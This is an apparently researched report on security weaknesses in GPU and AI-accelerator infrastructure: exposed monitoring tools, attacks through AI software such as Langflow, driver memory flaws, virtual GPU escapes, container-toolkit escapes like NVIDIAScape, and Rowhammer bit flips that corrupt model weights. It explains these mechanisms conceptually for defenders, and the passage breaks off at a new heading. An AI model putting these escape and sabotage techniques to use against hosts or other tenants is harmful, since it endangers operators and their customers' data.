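People in the industry often say that GPU operators put off updates to avoid interrupting long jobs. This is plausible because installing a new kernel driver normally means stopping every program that uses the GPU, and a training run can last for weeks. But there is little public evidence of how often they do. The known attacks do show slow patching, but in software that is easier to restart. In April 2026, LiteLLM's developers fixed the flaw that PoeLLM probably used, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, and the attackers began scanning widely in May. Restarting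 a gateway like LiteLLM doesn't interrupt a training run, so the owners of the infected servers must have had other reasons for the delay, or didn't know about the flaw.

### Lava's scans of GPU monitoring tools

Many operators expose information about their GPU servers that attackers can read without breaking in. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads each GPU's temperature, power and memory use, workload and errors, and publishes them over the network for the operator's monitoring system. The security company Lava scanned the public internet for copies of the tool four times between March and May 2026.

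Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that Lava found more than 2,000 servers that gave out information about their GPUs without requiring a password. Together they listed more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations, and Lava estimated the hardware's value at about $100 million. Each GPU reports a unique identifier, so a chip can be counted once even if it appears in several scans.

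Exposed GPU monitors let outsiders see the exact GPU models, how heavily their owner was using them and whether they had faults. Nearly 60% of the GPUs were idle when Lava looked, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. Knowing which GPUs are idle could help a criminal who had another way in, since cryptocurrency mining software on an idle GPU is less likely to slow anyone's work and be noticed.

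Lava also found 12,096 machines publishing data about high-speed network adapters through a second tool, Node Exporter. Some revealed their operating system, kernel and firmware versions, which an attacker could match against lists of known flaws. Where a server exposed both tools, Lava could connect its GPUs' activity to the software and network around them.

More seriously, about a quarter of the servers with DCGM Exporter also exposed diagnostic pages meant for developers, and anyone could open enough of these at once to use up the tool's memory and crash it. Lava first assumed the operators had misconfigured their servers, but then reproduced the fault with an unmodified copy of NVIDIA's official container. A crash would leave the operator unable to see the state of the GPUs, and the extra load could slow other work on the host. NVIDIA published the flaw as CVE-2026-47483 on 28 July 2026,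 rated it high severity (8.2), and fixed it in version 4.8.2.

The official record of the flaw, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), rates its effect on availability as high, the leak of information as low and its effect on data integrity as none. It lists no known exploitation at the time of publication. An attacker couldn't use the flaw to take over the host, run a program on it or copy a model.

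Lava's figures for GPUs in China are less certain than its totals. The first report gave 1,967, while the October follow-up gave 4,724. The two may cover different sets of scans, and an internet address is only a rough guide to where a machine is.

Responsibility for the exposure is often unclear. At the GPU cloud provider Voltage Park, customers had installed all 71 exposed copies of DCGM Exporter. Lava's co-founder Yakir Kadkoda told Cybernews (*Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*) that providers are growing faster than they can secure their systems, and that customers often don't know what they are inheriting. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) is similarly critical of companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. These are opinions, and Lava's scans don't show whether GPU operators are more careless than operators of other servers.

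### How attackers have got in

In the known criminal campaigns, attackers got in through services that owners had left open to the internet or through flaws in the AI software running on the servers. They didn't need hardware flaws. Microsoft thinks the attackers in one of its three cases probably bypassed the login page of Kestra, a tool for automating tasks. The ransomware attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. That flaw had been on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities for more than a year. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA added a second Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to the list on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. No NVIDIA flaw was on the list at the last count.

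This fits the wider pattern in cloud computing. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that in the second half of 2025, attackers increasingly got in through loose firewall rules and unpatched software that customers managed themselves. Google has an interest in saying its infrastructure was secure, but Wiz's *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* also concluded that AI had mostly created more places to make familiar mistakes.

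Once inside, the attackers often didn't need a driver flaw to gain more privileges. Many clusters in the first ShadowRay campaign already ran jobs as root. On the Kestra and Langflow servers, the attackers landed inside a container, but the owners had given that container access to the controls of the host's container software, so the attackers could reach beyond it without finding a flaw in the container.

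Researchers found most of these campaigns through decoys, internet traffic and exposed dashboards. These methods would probably miss a tenant attacking other tenants on a shared server. Such a tenant would also have the most use for a driver or hardware flaw, because there may be no easier way to reach other tenants' data on a well-run server.

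## Flaws in accelerator drivers

A tenant on a shared GPU server can't write to the kernel's memory, but can ask the GPU driver to do work that involves writing there. The driver has the kernel's full privileges, so a malformed request that triggers a bug in the driver may give an ordinary program control of the host.

On Linux, programs send these requests through the GPU's device files. Each request names an operation and includes a block of data, which may contain sizes, memory addresses and lists of other objects. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* describes four NVIDIA modules inside the host's kernel, the main one of which receives most of these requests. Together, they must track memory on two processors that run at their own pace, and clean up when a program crashes during a calculation.

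Much of the code in accelerator drivers could run outside the kernel, where a mistake would do less damage. Developers keep large parts of it inside because switching between the kernel and an ordinary process takes time, and GPU buyers want speed. They also write most of it in C, where memory errors are easy to make.

### How an unchecked length becomes a security flaw

Suppose a driver lets a program submit a list of buffers for the GPU to use and specify how many entries the list has, but sets aside kernel memory for only 16. If the program specifies 20 and the driver copies all 20 without checking that they fit, the last four overwrite whatever the kernel keeps next to the list. This out-of-bounds write would most likely cause a crash, but an attacker who can influence what sits next to the list may be able to overwrite something more useful, such as the record of which user a process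 belongs to. The attacker's process could then run as root.

The driver could instead reserve as much memory as the list needs, by multiplying the number of entries by 16 bytes. If it stores the result as a 32-bit number, that number can be at most 4,294,967,295. A list of 268,435,457 entries needs 4,294,967,312 bytes, so the result wraps around to 16, which is an integer overflow. The driver then reserves enough memory for only one entry and starts copying all 268 million, which writes data past the end of the reserved memory (an out-of-bounds write).

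A use-after-free occurs when software uses memory that has already been released. For example, a program might ask the driver to release a buffer while another part of the driver still holds its address. The kernel can then reallocate that memory, and the next write to the old address changes whatever data is now stored there. The mistake is easy to make in a GPU driver because the CPU may finish with a buffer long before the GPU does.

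CVE-2022-0330, in the Linux driver for Intel GPUs, was a hardware version of the same problem. The driver released pages of memory without clearing the GPU's cached address translations for them, so a program on the GPU could still reach pages that the kernel had since reassigned. The missing buffer check in AMD's driver, CVE-2025-40334, is closer to the first example.

Some timing errors don't show up in the source code. Compilers and processors reorder memory operations to save time, which can separate a check from the action it was meant to protect. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026) lists one such flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver. Its severity score is only 4.7 because NVIDIA expects it to crash the system at worst.

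### NVIDIA's driver bulletins

NVIDIA announces driver flaws in batches, and its bulletins of October 2025 and January, May and September 2026 are a fair guide to their usual severity. In the September bulletin, by far the largest, nearly two-thirds of the display-driver flaws were high severity and the rest were medium. "Display driver" is NVIDIA's name for the main GPU driver, even on servers with no screen. Some of the September flaws were in firmware, and Security NEXT reports that they included all the memory errors described above, missing access controls, and cases where the code treats one type of data as another.

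A typical high-severity flaw requires little of an attacker who is already on the machine. CVE-2026-24190, from the May bulletin, scores 7.8 because an attacker with an ordinary local account can exploit it easily and do severe harm, according to GCVE's record. The driver failed to check whether the caller had permission for the operation, so the cause was not a memory error.

The worst flaw in that bulletin was CVE-2026-24187, a use-after-free in the Linux driver that scored 8.8. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that requires local access can score above 8.4 only if its effects extend beyond the vulnerable component, so NVIDIA probably judged that this one's did. TechRadar lists the possible results as code execution, privilege escalation, data theft and system crashes. An assessment in GCVE's record rates the technical impact as total, but lists no exploitation and describes an attack as hard to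 automate.

Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) covers the same bulletin but counts 15 flaws, one more than TechRadar, and rates them all low. It lists local access as a requirement, and at least one flaw requires an account that already has high privileges. A low rating may be about right for a desktop PC, because an intruder who can run programs there already has most of what they wanted.

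Research computing centres took the flaws more seriously. EGI SVG's *HIGH risk Nvidia driver vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security group of a network that links such centres across Europe, called for urgent action on machines open to unprivileged users. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), from a similar network in the United States, identified the Linux driver flaws as the most relevant to its members. These centres run programs from thousands of researchers, so they can take little reassurance from the fact that an attacker needs local access.

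The bulletins also cover products that no AI server uses. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists three flaws from October 2025 with scores from 7.8 to 8.2. The highest-scoring flaw concerns how a driver finds a Windows software library, and another is in Project G-Assist, an assistant for video game players. Vulners' *CVE-2025-33217* describes two flaws from January 2026, both in the Windows driver. An operator of Linux servers can ignore many entries like these, but not the May ones, because the UAE Cyber Security Council advisory for that month lists Tesla, NVIDIA's older brand for data-centre cards, among the affected products.

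In its bulletins, NVIDIA describes what a successful attack "might" lead to, often in the same words for different flaws, but doesn't show that anyone has carried one out. *CUDA de Grâce*, a conference talk by two IBM researchers, provides better evidence. Palmiotti and Lovejoy (2025) exploited NVIDIA's kernel driver to break out of a container and attack other tenants of the same AI cloud infrastructure. The attack took specialist skill, but it shows that at least some of these flaws can have the effects the bulletins warn of.

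### Virtual GPUs: from guest to host

A flaw in the ordinary driver lets a program take over the operating system it runs in. If that system is a virtual machine with a whole GPU to itself, the attacker gains only the control that a cloud customer already has over their own virtual machine. Virtual GPUs are riskier because part of their software runs outside the virtual machine.

In NVIDIA's product, each virtual machine (the guest) has its own driver, which passes requests to the Virtual GPU Manager on the host. A customer with root access in the guest can replace its driver with hostile code and send the manager anything. A memory error in the manager may therefore give the customer access to the host, where other customers' virtual machines also run.

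Errors like this have turned up regularly. GCVE (2025) records one from August 2025, CVE-2025-23284, in which a malicious guest could write past the end of a buffer in the manager and possibly run code there. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for October describes a guest making the manager use a pointer, a stored memory address, before it had been set. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) for January describes a use-after-free in the manager that a guest could trigger, and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24200 (GCVE-0-2026-24200)* (2026) describes another from May.

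The September 2026 bulletin added 16 virtual GPU flaws, including its only critical one. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) identifies that flaw as CVE-2026-47574, in the Linux version of the manager, with a score of 9.9. It also counts 76 high-severity and 37 medium-severity flaws in the whole bulletin. Subtracting the display-driver flaws leaves 13 high and two medium for virtual GPUs, so the virtual GPU flaws were more severe on average than the rest.

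Under CVSS 3.1, which NVIDIA used for its May flaws, a flaw that requires local access can score at most 9.3. If NVIDIA used the same version in September, the score of 9.9 means it judged that attackers could reach this flaw over a network. An affected host would then be at much greater risk than one with a typical driver flaw, which scores 7.8.

Some virtual GPU flaws have milder effects. According to GCVE, CVE-2025-23290 let a guest read usage figures for the whole GPU, which activity in other virtual machines could affect. An attacker might learn when another virtual machine was busy, but would find it hard to learn much more.

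There is no public evidence that attackers have used any of these flaws to cross from a guest to a host. The records for CVE-2025-23284 and CVE-2026-24200 both list exploitation as "none", but the assessment for CVE-2025-23284 was made three days after publication, so it is little help in judging what has happened since.

Flaws in the virtual GPU manager don't affect operators who don't use virtual GPUs, because they don't run it. Operators who share a card among containers have a different weakness, because all the containers use the same kernel driver on the host, even if the chip is divided into hardware partitions.

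### Real attacks on phone GPUs

The evidence of real attacks on accelerator drivers comes from phones rather than servers. In March 2023, Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers and spyware companies, described a case in which someone had sent text messages with malicious links to Samsung phones in the United Arab Emirates. The links exploited a chain of flaws that began in the browser and later included two in the kernel driver for Arm's Mali GPU. Arm had fixed one of these two in January 2022, but Samsung's latest phone software still lacked the fix when Google found the attack in December 2022.

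In October 2023, Arm reported signs of limited, targeted attacks through CVE-2023-4211, a Mali flaw that gave ordinary programs access to memory the driver had already freed. In June 2025, Qualcomm disclosed three exploited flaws in its Adreno graphics technology. One was a use-after-free, and the other two let ordinary programs run unauthorized commands on the GPU.

Data centres have the same basic weakness. Tenants' programs can call the GPU driver, as phone apps can, and data-centre drivers contain the same types of memory error as phone drivers. The phone attacks also show that real attackers are willing and able to exploit GPU drivers.

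Most of the flaws in phone GPU drivers don't affect servers, because NVIDIA's and AMD's server GPUs use different drivers. The attackers' motives differ too. Spyware companies can spend heavily on breaking into one person's phone. The phone's operating system blocks apps from using most other parts of the kernel but has to let them draw on the screen, so the GPU driver is one of the few ways in. A program in a container on a server can usually call far more of the kernel, and an intruder may not need a kernel flaw, as the ShadowRay break-ins showed.

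Servers can also get driver fixes sooner than phones. A fix for a Mali driver goes from Arm to the phone maker and then to the phone, and each step can add months. A company that runs its own NVIDIA servers can install a new driver the day NVIDIA releases it, if it is willing to interrupt the work running on them.

Phones have separate AI chips as well, and their drivers have had less attention. GitHub's *Fall of the machines* shows how to exploit flaws in the driver for Qualcomm's neural processor, which was present in many phones released after late 2019, including Samsung's Galaxy S20. Its author knew of only one other public flaw in that driver. Because so few people had looked for flaws, the small number found is weak evidence that the code was safe.

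### Confused deputies

Some accelerators can be dangerous even if their drivers have no memory errors. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected folder. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save its output under the name of a billing file in the folder, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own permission on behalf of a user who had none, with no way to distinguish its permissions from the user's.

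An accelerator can be a confused deputy because DMA bypasses the CPU's checks on which memory a program may use. If a malicious program gives the chip an address that the program cannot access, and nothing checks whether the program is allowed to use it, the chip reads or writes that memory on the program's behalf.

In *Speed Kills*, published in May, Danduri and Machiry (2026) looked for this problem in seven AI accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. The chips are for edge devices, which run AI models locally in products such as cameras, cars and industrial machines. The researchers built a tool called DeputyHunt, which uses a language model to help work out how each accelerator handles memory by examining its software and watching it run. They then used the results to assess whether an attack was possible.

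The attack was possible on six of the seven accelerators. Danduri and Machiry estimate that the problem affects more than 128 chip designs and more than 100 million devices. They don't report any real-world attacks, and their estimate doesn't by itself show that a particular vendor's accelerator is vulnerable, since the attack failed on one of the seven. The vendors acknowledged the findings, which received a single CVE number, CVE-2025-66425.

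Danduri's slides for a talk also titled *Speed Kills* use an NXP chip to explain how the weakness arises. The main processor keeps a separate page table for each program, but the accelerator has one set of page tables for all programs and no record of which program sent a command or which memory that program may use. Programs write their commands into memory that they share with the kernel and the accelerator, to avoid the delay of going through the kernel each time. Danduri argues that even if the designers keep the kernel's own memory out of reach, one program can still interfere with another's data.

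An IOMMU can't fully solve this because, when several programs' data must be reachable at once, it can't distinguish which program's command caused a particular access. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are better protected here because each process has its own GPU page table. Whatever the study found about an NVIDIA edge accelerator may therefore not apply to an H100.

The question of whether a chip can identify which tenant sent a command also applies to the accelerators that AWS and Google design for their own clouds. It matters much more if customers share an accelerator, because a customer with an entire one has no neighbours on the chip to attack.

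### Fixes and their limits

The most direct fix is for the driver to check every size, address and permission before it acts on a request. The Linux driver for Arm's Ethos-U, a small AI accelerator for embedded devices, needs these checks because it handles command lists, memory addresses and data descriptions from ordinary programs. *Security Lessons from Auditing the Linux accel/ethosu Driver* (Bilal, 2026) reports seven fixes that Linux adopted in 2026 for problems including out-of-bounds accesses and arithmetic overflows. Maintainers also added the fixes to older supported versions where appropriate.

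Seven fixes in one young driver is encouraging for a single audit, but each check covers only the mistake someone noticed. Checks can also fail if a program changes its data after the driver has approved it, so the driver has to copy the data before checking it. For commands that a program normally sends directly to the chip, copying and checking would lose some of the speed the design was meant to provide.

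In slides, Danduri proposes two ways to stop confused-deputy attacks. The kernel driver could inspect every command before the accelerator receives it, though vendors might first have to publish the closed code that assembles the commands. Alternatively, the accelerator's firmware could request the main processor's approval for each memory access. Danduri and Machiry developed a defence that validates accesses on demand and measured a slowdown of about 15% in a simulator, which they call minimal. The slowdown varies by task, and a third-party listing of their results gives 0.56% for matrix multiplication but 47% for MobileNetV2, an image-recognition model designed for small devices. A manufacturer that chose its chip for speed might well reject a defence that slows it that much.

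Developers can also give hostile programs less to attack by removing operations that few programs use, or by blocking them for tenants who don't need them. They can move code out of the kernel into an ordinary process, so that a flaw there gives an attacker fewer rights, but the extra switching can slow the GPU down. Moving work to the GPU's own management processor reduces the amount of code on the host but doesn't eliminate flaws, as the firmware errors in the September bulletin show. It can also put the host at risk if the kernel driver uses whatever the GPU writes back without checking it, a weakness that Lin and colleagues exploited.

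Memory-safe languages would prevent many of the errors in the bulletins. In Rust, the compiler rejects most code that could use memory after releasing it, and the program stops if it tries to write past the end of a list. Linux developers have been working on Nova, a Rust driver for NVIDIA GPUs. Such a driver still needs some code that bypasses the compiler's protection to control the hardware, and rewriting millions of lines of existing code would take years.

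Rust also wouldn't have helped with CVE-2026-24190, because a programmer can leave out a permission check in any language. It wouldn't stop a confused deputy attack either. The compiler can check how the driver uses memory on the CPU, but it can't stop an accelerator from writing to the wrong address by DMA.

Until better drivers arrive, operators depend on patches. HardverFokusz.hu reports that the September fixes extended to NVIDIA's Maxwell, Pascal and Volta cards, the oldest of which date from 2014. But a patch protects only machines that install it, and an update can cause new problems. Tom's Guide's *New Nvidia bug is killing SSDs* describes a fault in two recent Windows drivers for gaming PCs, one of them released on 12 November 2026, that could write as much as 30 GB an hour to a log file and wear out the computer's drive. Some users took the fault as proof that they were right never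 to update. A similar fault in a server driver would give operators, who already have to stop long jobs to update, another reason to wait.

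## Escapes from GPU containers

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU, runs with root privileges before a container's own program starts. Flaws in the toolkit have let a malicious container take over the host without attacking the GPU driver.

A container starts from an image, a package with the program, its files and settings. The same image should run on many machines, so it can't include any one server's device files or driver libraries. The toolkit has to add those each time a container starts.

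NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains how this works with Docker, a common program for running containers. Docker writes a description of the new container, and the toolkit adds a helper program, called a hook, to that description. A standard tool called runC then creates the container and runs the hook before the container's own program starts. The hook reads the description to see which GPUs the container should get, and adds them.

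The hook runs on the host as root, but it works on files from the container image. Wiz, a cloud security company, points out that some of the restrictions on the container aren't yet in force when the hook runs. If an attacker made the image, a privileged program is handling files that the attacker controls. This is much like the confused deputy problem in accelerators, except that the privileged component here is ordinary software.

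Many companies use software called Kubernetes to run containers across a cluster. NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs and manages the toolkit on these clusters, so flaws in the toolkit have required updates to the Operator too.

According to Wiz, its researchers began by studying NVIDIA's kernel modules to find out whether customers who share a GPU could reach each other's models, prompts or datasets. They set that work aside to study the toolkit when they saw how many possible ways out of a container it offered.

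### Four flaws in under two years

| Flaw | Disclosed | Type of error | CVSS score | Toolkit version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | File changes between check and use | 9.0 | 1.16.2 (incomplete) |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | File changes between check and use | 8.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | July 2025 | Privileged hook accepts the image's settings | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
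| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | File changes between check and use | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |

Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September. It was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks a file and later uses it, assuming that nothing has changed. The toolkit made some CUDA libraries in the image available in a second folder of the same container. It located the files first, but a specially made image could change where a path led before the toolkit used it. The toolkit would then make the host's entire file system visible inside the container.

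The attacker could only read those files, but they included the control channel for the host's container software, which still accepted commands. The attacker could use it to start a new container with full rights over the host. Wiz found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers and in some cases allowed complete control of a Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. AWS confirmed that the flaw affected its managed Kubernetes service and its Bottlerocket operating system, and released updated versions of both (Wiz, 2024).

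The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's software for isolating containers more strongly by putting an extra layer between them and the host's kernel. That layer presumably helped little because the toolkit prepared the container's files from outside it. Servers that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of describing the devices a container needs, were not affected because CDI bypassed the faulty code.

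NVIDIA's first fix made the toolkit skip folders and links when it added libraries, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The company's security team then found that this fix left a vulnerability, which became CVE-2025-23359. Wiz withheld the technical details until NVIDIA released a second fix in February 2025. Systems updated promptly in September 2024 therefore remained exposed for four and a half months.

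The second fix, in version 1.17.4, stopped adding the libraries by default. This was safer than adding another check, but some users needed the feature to run containers with newer CUDA libraries on hosts with older drivers. Version 1.17.5 restored it through a new hook, which Wiz then found a way to exploit.

Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) records that Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of Wiz won $30,000 in May 2025 for an attack on the toolkit. Wiz named the flaw NVIDIAScape. Programs take some settings from environment variables, which are named values usually inherited from whatever started the program. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the new hook ran as root on the host but inherited its environment variables from the container image. Some environment variables can change which code a program loads, so a hostile image could make the hook run the attacker's code as root.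 The image needed only three lines of configuration and one malicious file.

NVIDIA scored the flaw 9.0, assuming an attacker on a neighbouring network, while the Zero Day Initiative scored it 8.8, assuming an attacker with access to the machine itself. Neither assumption fits a cloud customer who can upload a container image from anywhere.

CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces NVIDIA's bulletin, which lists toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1 as the fixed versions. Wiz lists Operator 25.3.1 as affected, which appears to be a mistake. Administrators who couldn't update immediately could turn off the new hook with a setting. The update also fixed CVE-2025-23267, a flaw in another hook with a severity score of 8.5. Researchers at Huawei Cloud had found that the flaw could let a malicious image tamper with data or cause a crash.

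NVIDIA's bulletin is unclear about who was at risk. It lists all versions up to 1.17.7 as affected, with the qualification "CDI mode only for versions prior to 1.17.5". This probably means only servers using CDI were exposed in older versions, the reverse of the situation in 2024. Red Hat seems to interpret it the opposite way in *CVE-2025-23267*, which treats CDI mode as safe in later versions.

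CVE-2026-24260, which NVIDIA published on 1 July 2026, is another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The public record doesn't specify which files or start-up step are involved. It lists the attack complexity as high, probably because the attacker has to get the timing right. The flaw affects the toolkit up to version 1.19.0 and, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), the GPU Operator up to 26.3.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so the practical fix is to update.

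The fix was available by late May, more than a month before the announcement. But the change list in NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.19.1* mentions no security problem, so administrators had no obvious reason to install it quickly. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) includes an AI-written summary from 1 August that tells readers to wait for a fix, even though AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026) had already announced a corrected package for Amazon Linux.

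### The 37% estimate

Wiz estimated that NVIDIAScape affected 37% of cloud environments (The Hacker News, 2025), but its analysis of the flaw doesn't explain how it reached that number. The best clue is the estimate for the 2024 flaw, which Security Affairs' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw could allow access to the underlying host* gives as 33%, based on more than 100,000 public cloud environments. Wiz's own headline for the 2024 flaw gave a figure of over 35%.

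These environments probably belonged to Wiz's customers, since Wiz would need access to a machine to see which software it runs. Companies that pay for cloud security software may not be typical. A "cloud environment" is also much larger than a server. If Wiz counted every environment with at least one vulnerable machine, as is usual for such figures, the 37% figure is a poor guide to the share of servers or GPUs at risk.

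The estimates for 2024 and 2025 are close because both flaws affected nearly every version of the toolkit available when NVIDIA announced them. Wiz was probably measuring roughly how many environments had any version of the toolkit installed.

An attack works only if the server uses the toolkit to start containers, uses the faulty hook or mode, and runs an image that an attacker made or altered. Many ready-made virtual machine images for AI work include the toolkit whether or not the customer needs it. Wiz advises administrators to find where the toolkit is in use and update those machines first.

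A scanner that checks only version numbers can't make these distinctions. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* notes that its scanner, Nessus, didn't test for the flaw and relied on the version the software reported. Nessus would presumably still flag a server whose administrator had turned off the hook.

The 37% figure could also miss some of the companies most at risk. When a company sends its containers to a managed GPU service, the provider runs the toolkit. A scan of the company's own cloud account might therefore find nothing, even when its data sits on a vulnerable host.

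### Who supplies the container image

On a shared GPU service that accepts customers' own containers, an attacker needs only an account to upload a hostile image, which the provider's toolkit then starts. Once the attacker is root on the host, they can read or change the models and data of everyone else on that machine. Wiz says it had already used similar container escapes to reach customer data at the AI model host Replicate and the cloud provider DigitalOcean.

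A company that runs only its own images is much harder to attack this way. The attacker would have to tamper with an image in the company's store or a public image that its developers build on, or persuade an employee to download a malicious one. In a large company, an employee or intruder with permission to start containers on a shared cluster could also carry out the attack. The server doesn't need to be reachable from the internet, because it fetches the image itself.

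These flaws occur while a container starts, so an intruder who breaks into a chatbot that is already running usually can't use them directly. The intruder would also need a way to start another container from an image they control. However, any running program with access to the GPU can try to exploit driver flaws.

Companies can considerably reduce the risk by controlling where their container images come from, even before they install updates. A service that runs its customers' images can't do this, so it depends on quick updates or stronger isolation, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer.

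Updates have sometimes been slow. Tenable's *SUSE SLES15 / openSUSE 15 Security Update* (2026) lists a fix that SUSE, a Linux supplier, issued for the 2024 flaws in February 2026, about 17 months after NVIDIA's.

### No recorded attacks

There is no public record of criminals using any of the four flaws. MITRE's (2025) official entry for NVIDIAScape includes a CISA assessment that lists no exploitation, but CISA made that assessment within a day of publication. OpenCVE's entry for the 2026 flaw also lists no exploitation and gives the likelihood of exploitation as under 1%.

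Wiz has published detailed instructions for exploiting the 2024 flaw and NVIDIAScape, so a lack of know-how is unlikely to be the reason. Attackers may have had easier options. For instance, the containers on the Kestra and Langflow servers already had the access to the host's controls that an attacker would have to gain through the 2024 flaw. Attacks on shared services may also have gone unnoticed.

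### Containers as a security boundary

Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and that a service with many customers should have at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. The toolkit's record supports this, as NVIDIA's bulletins and related advisories cover at least ten flaws in it between September 2024 and July 2026, including one of medium severity in November 2024 and three more in NVIDIA's January 2025 bulletin.

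However, these flaws are all in one add-on, so they don't show that the Linux kernel fails to keep ordinary containers apart. A few researchers found many of them by returning repeatedly to the same code, sometimes for prize money, and other software might look just as bad under that much attention. Virtual machines don't remove the problem either, as the critical flaw in NVIDIA's virtual GPU manager showed in September 2026.

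NVIDIA has also improved the design of its Container Toolkit. Version 1.17.7 isolated one of the hooks more tightly from the host, and version 1.18.0 made the Container Device Interface (CDI) the default and began to retire the older method. If these flaws had come mainly from old code, they should have become rarer after those changes.

It is too early to say that they have, because the July 2026 flaw affected version 1.19.0, which came after the switch to CDI. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who had earlier helped break out of containers through NVIDIA's driver, demonstrated a new toolkit flaw in May 2026. Trend Micro (2026) was still keeping the contest's details secret in June, so it isn't clear whether this was the flaw NVIDIA announced in July. huntr's *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit*, a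 page on a site that pays for bug reports, lists a claimed container escape through a timing flaw in the CDI hooks. The site marked it as a duplicate, which suggests that someone else had reported the same problem but doesn't prove that it was real.

The risk seems to come from the task itself as much as from flaws in the code. As long as a program running as root has to prepare files supplied by a stranger, one missed check can give an attacker control of the host. A company that trusts its own images can reasonably accept that risk if it updates promptly. For a service that runs anyone's image, four serious escapes in 22 months are a strong argument against relying on the container alone.

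## Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Rowhammer exploits a physical weakness in memory chips, whereas the flaws in drivers and container software are programming mistakes that a vendor can correct with an update. An attacker who reads some parts of a chip very rapidly can change bits stored next to them, even bits that belong to another user or to the driver. Researchers first reported the effect in 2014, in CPU memory. Between July 2025 and August 2026, three research groups showed that it also works on some NVIDIA cards. They used it at first to spoil the output of AI models and later to gain root access on the host.

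### How reading memory can change it

GDDR and HBM are forms of DRAM, which stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell. Each chip arranges its cells in rows and groups the rows into banks. To read any part of a row, the chip activates the entire row and copies it into a buffer shared by all the rows in the bank.

Each activation also disturbs the neighbouring rows and lets a little of their charge leak. This usually does no harm, because the memory regularly refreshes every row to replace the charge that leaks away anyway. GDDR6, the version of GDDR in the cards that researchers have attacked, refreshes each row at least every 32 milliseconds. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates a row thousands of times between two refreshes, until a cell in a neighbouring row leaks enough charge to flip its bit.

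The page table can't prevent a Rowhammer attack, because the attacker's program reads only addresses that its page table allows. The damage happens on the memory chip, where neighbouring rows may hold different users' data.

Memory chips have become easier to attack as manufacturers have packed the cells more tightly. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which bits first flipped after 139,000 activations on DDR3 memory, 10,000 on the later DDR4 and 4,800 on LPDDR4, a low-power type. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) reports a typical figure of about 11,000 for the GDDR6 memory in NVIDIA's A6000 workstation card.

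Memory manufacturers responded with target row refresh. The chip tracks rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early, before any bits can flip. But it can track only a few rows at a time, so an attacker can activate many other rows as decoys, and the chip fails to detect the rows doing the damage. Hu and colleagues note that an earlier team used decoys to flip bits on roughly 30% of modern DDR4 modules despite this protection.

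### Why GPUs seemed harder to attack

For years, nearly all Rowhammer research concerned memory attached to CPUs. Memory on a separate graphics card was harder to attack for several reasons. An attacker has to activate different rows in the same bank, but NVIDIA doesn't disclose which addresses belong to which rows, even to administrators. A single memory request also takes about 300 nanoseconds on a GPU, compared with about 60 on a CPU, and GPU memory refreshes its rows at least as often, so a simple attack program can't activate a row often enough before the next refresh. The memory chips' built-in defences were also undocumented.

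Lin and colleagues worked out which addresses shared a memory bank by timing pairs of reads, because alternating between two rows takes longer when they are in the same bank. They then used many GPU threads at once to reach almost 500,000 row activations per refresh period, about five times as many as a single thread could achieve.

The GPUHammer attack produced only eight bit flips, in four memory banks of one A6000. Hu and colleagues report that the search for them took about 30 hours. But one flip in the right place can ruin an AI model. Many models store their weights as 16-bit numbers, in which a few bits set the scale. If the most significant of those bits flips in a weight of 0.5, the weight becomes 32,768. Lin and colleagues used single flips of this kind to reduce the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

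That attack sabotaged the victim's model but gave the attacker no access to the host. The attacker had to share the card with the victim and get part of the model into a vulnerable memory row.

### From a flipped bit to control of the GPU

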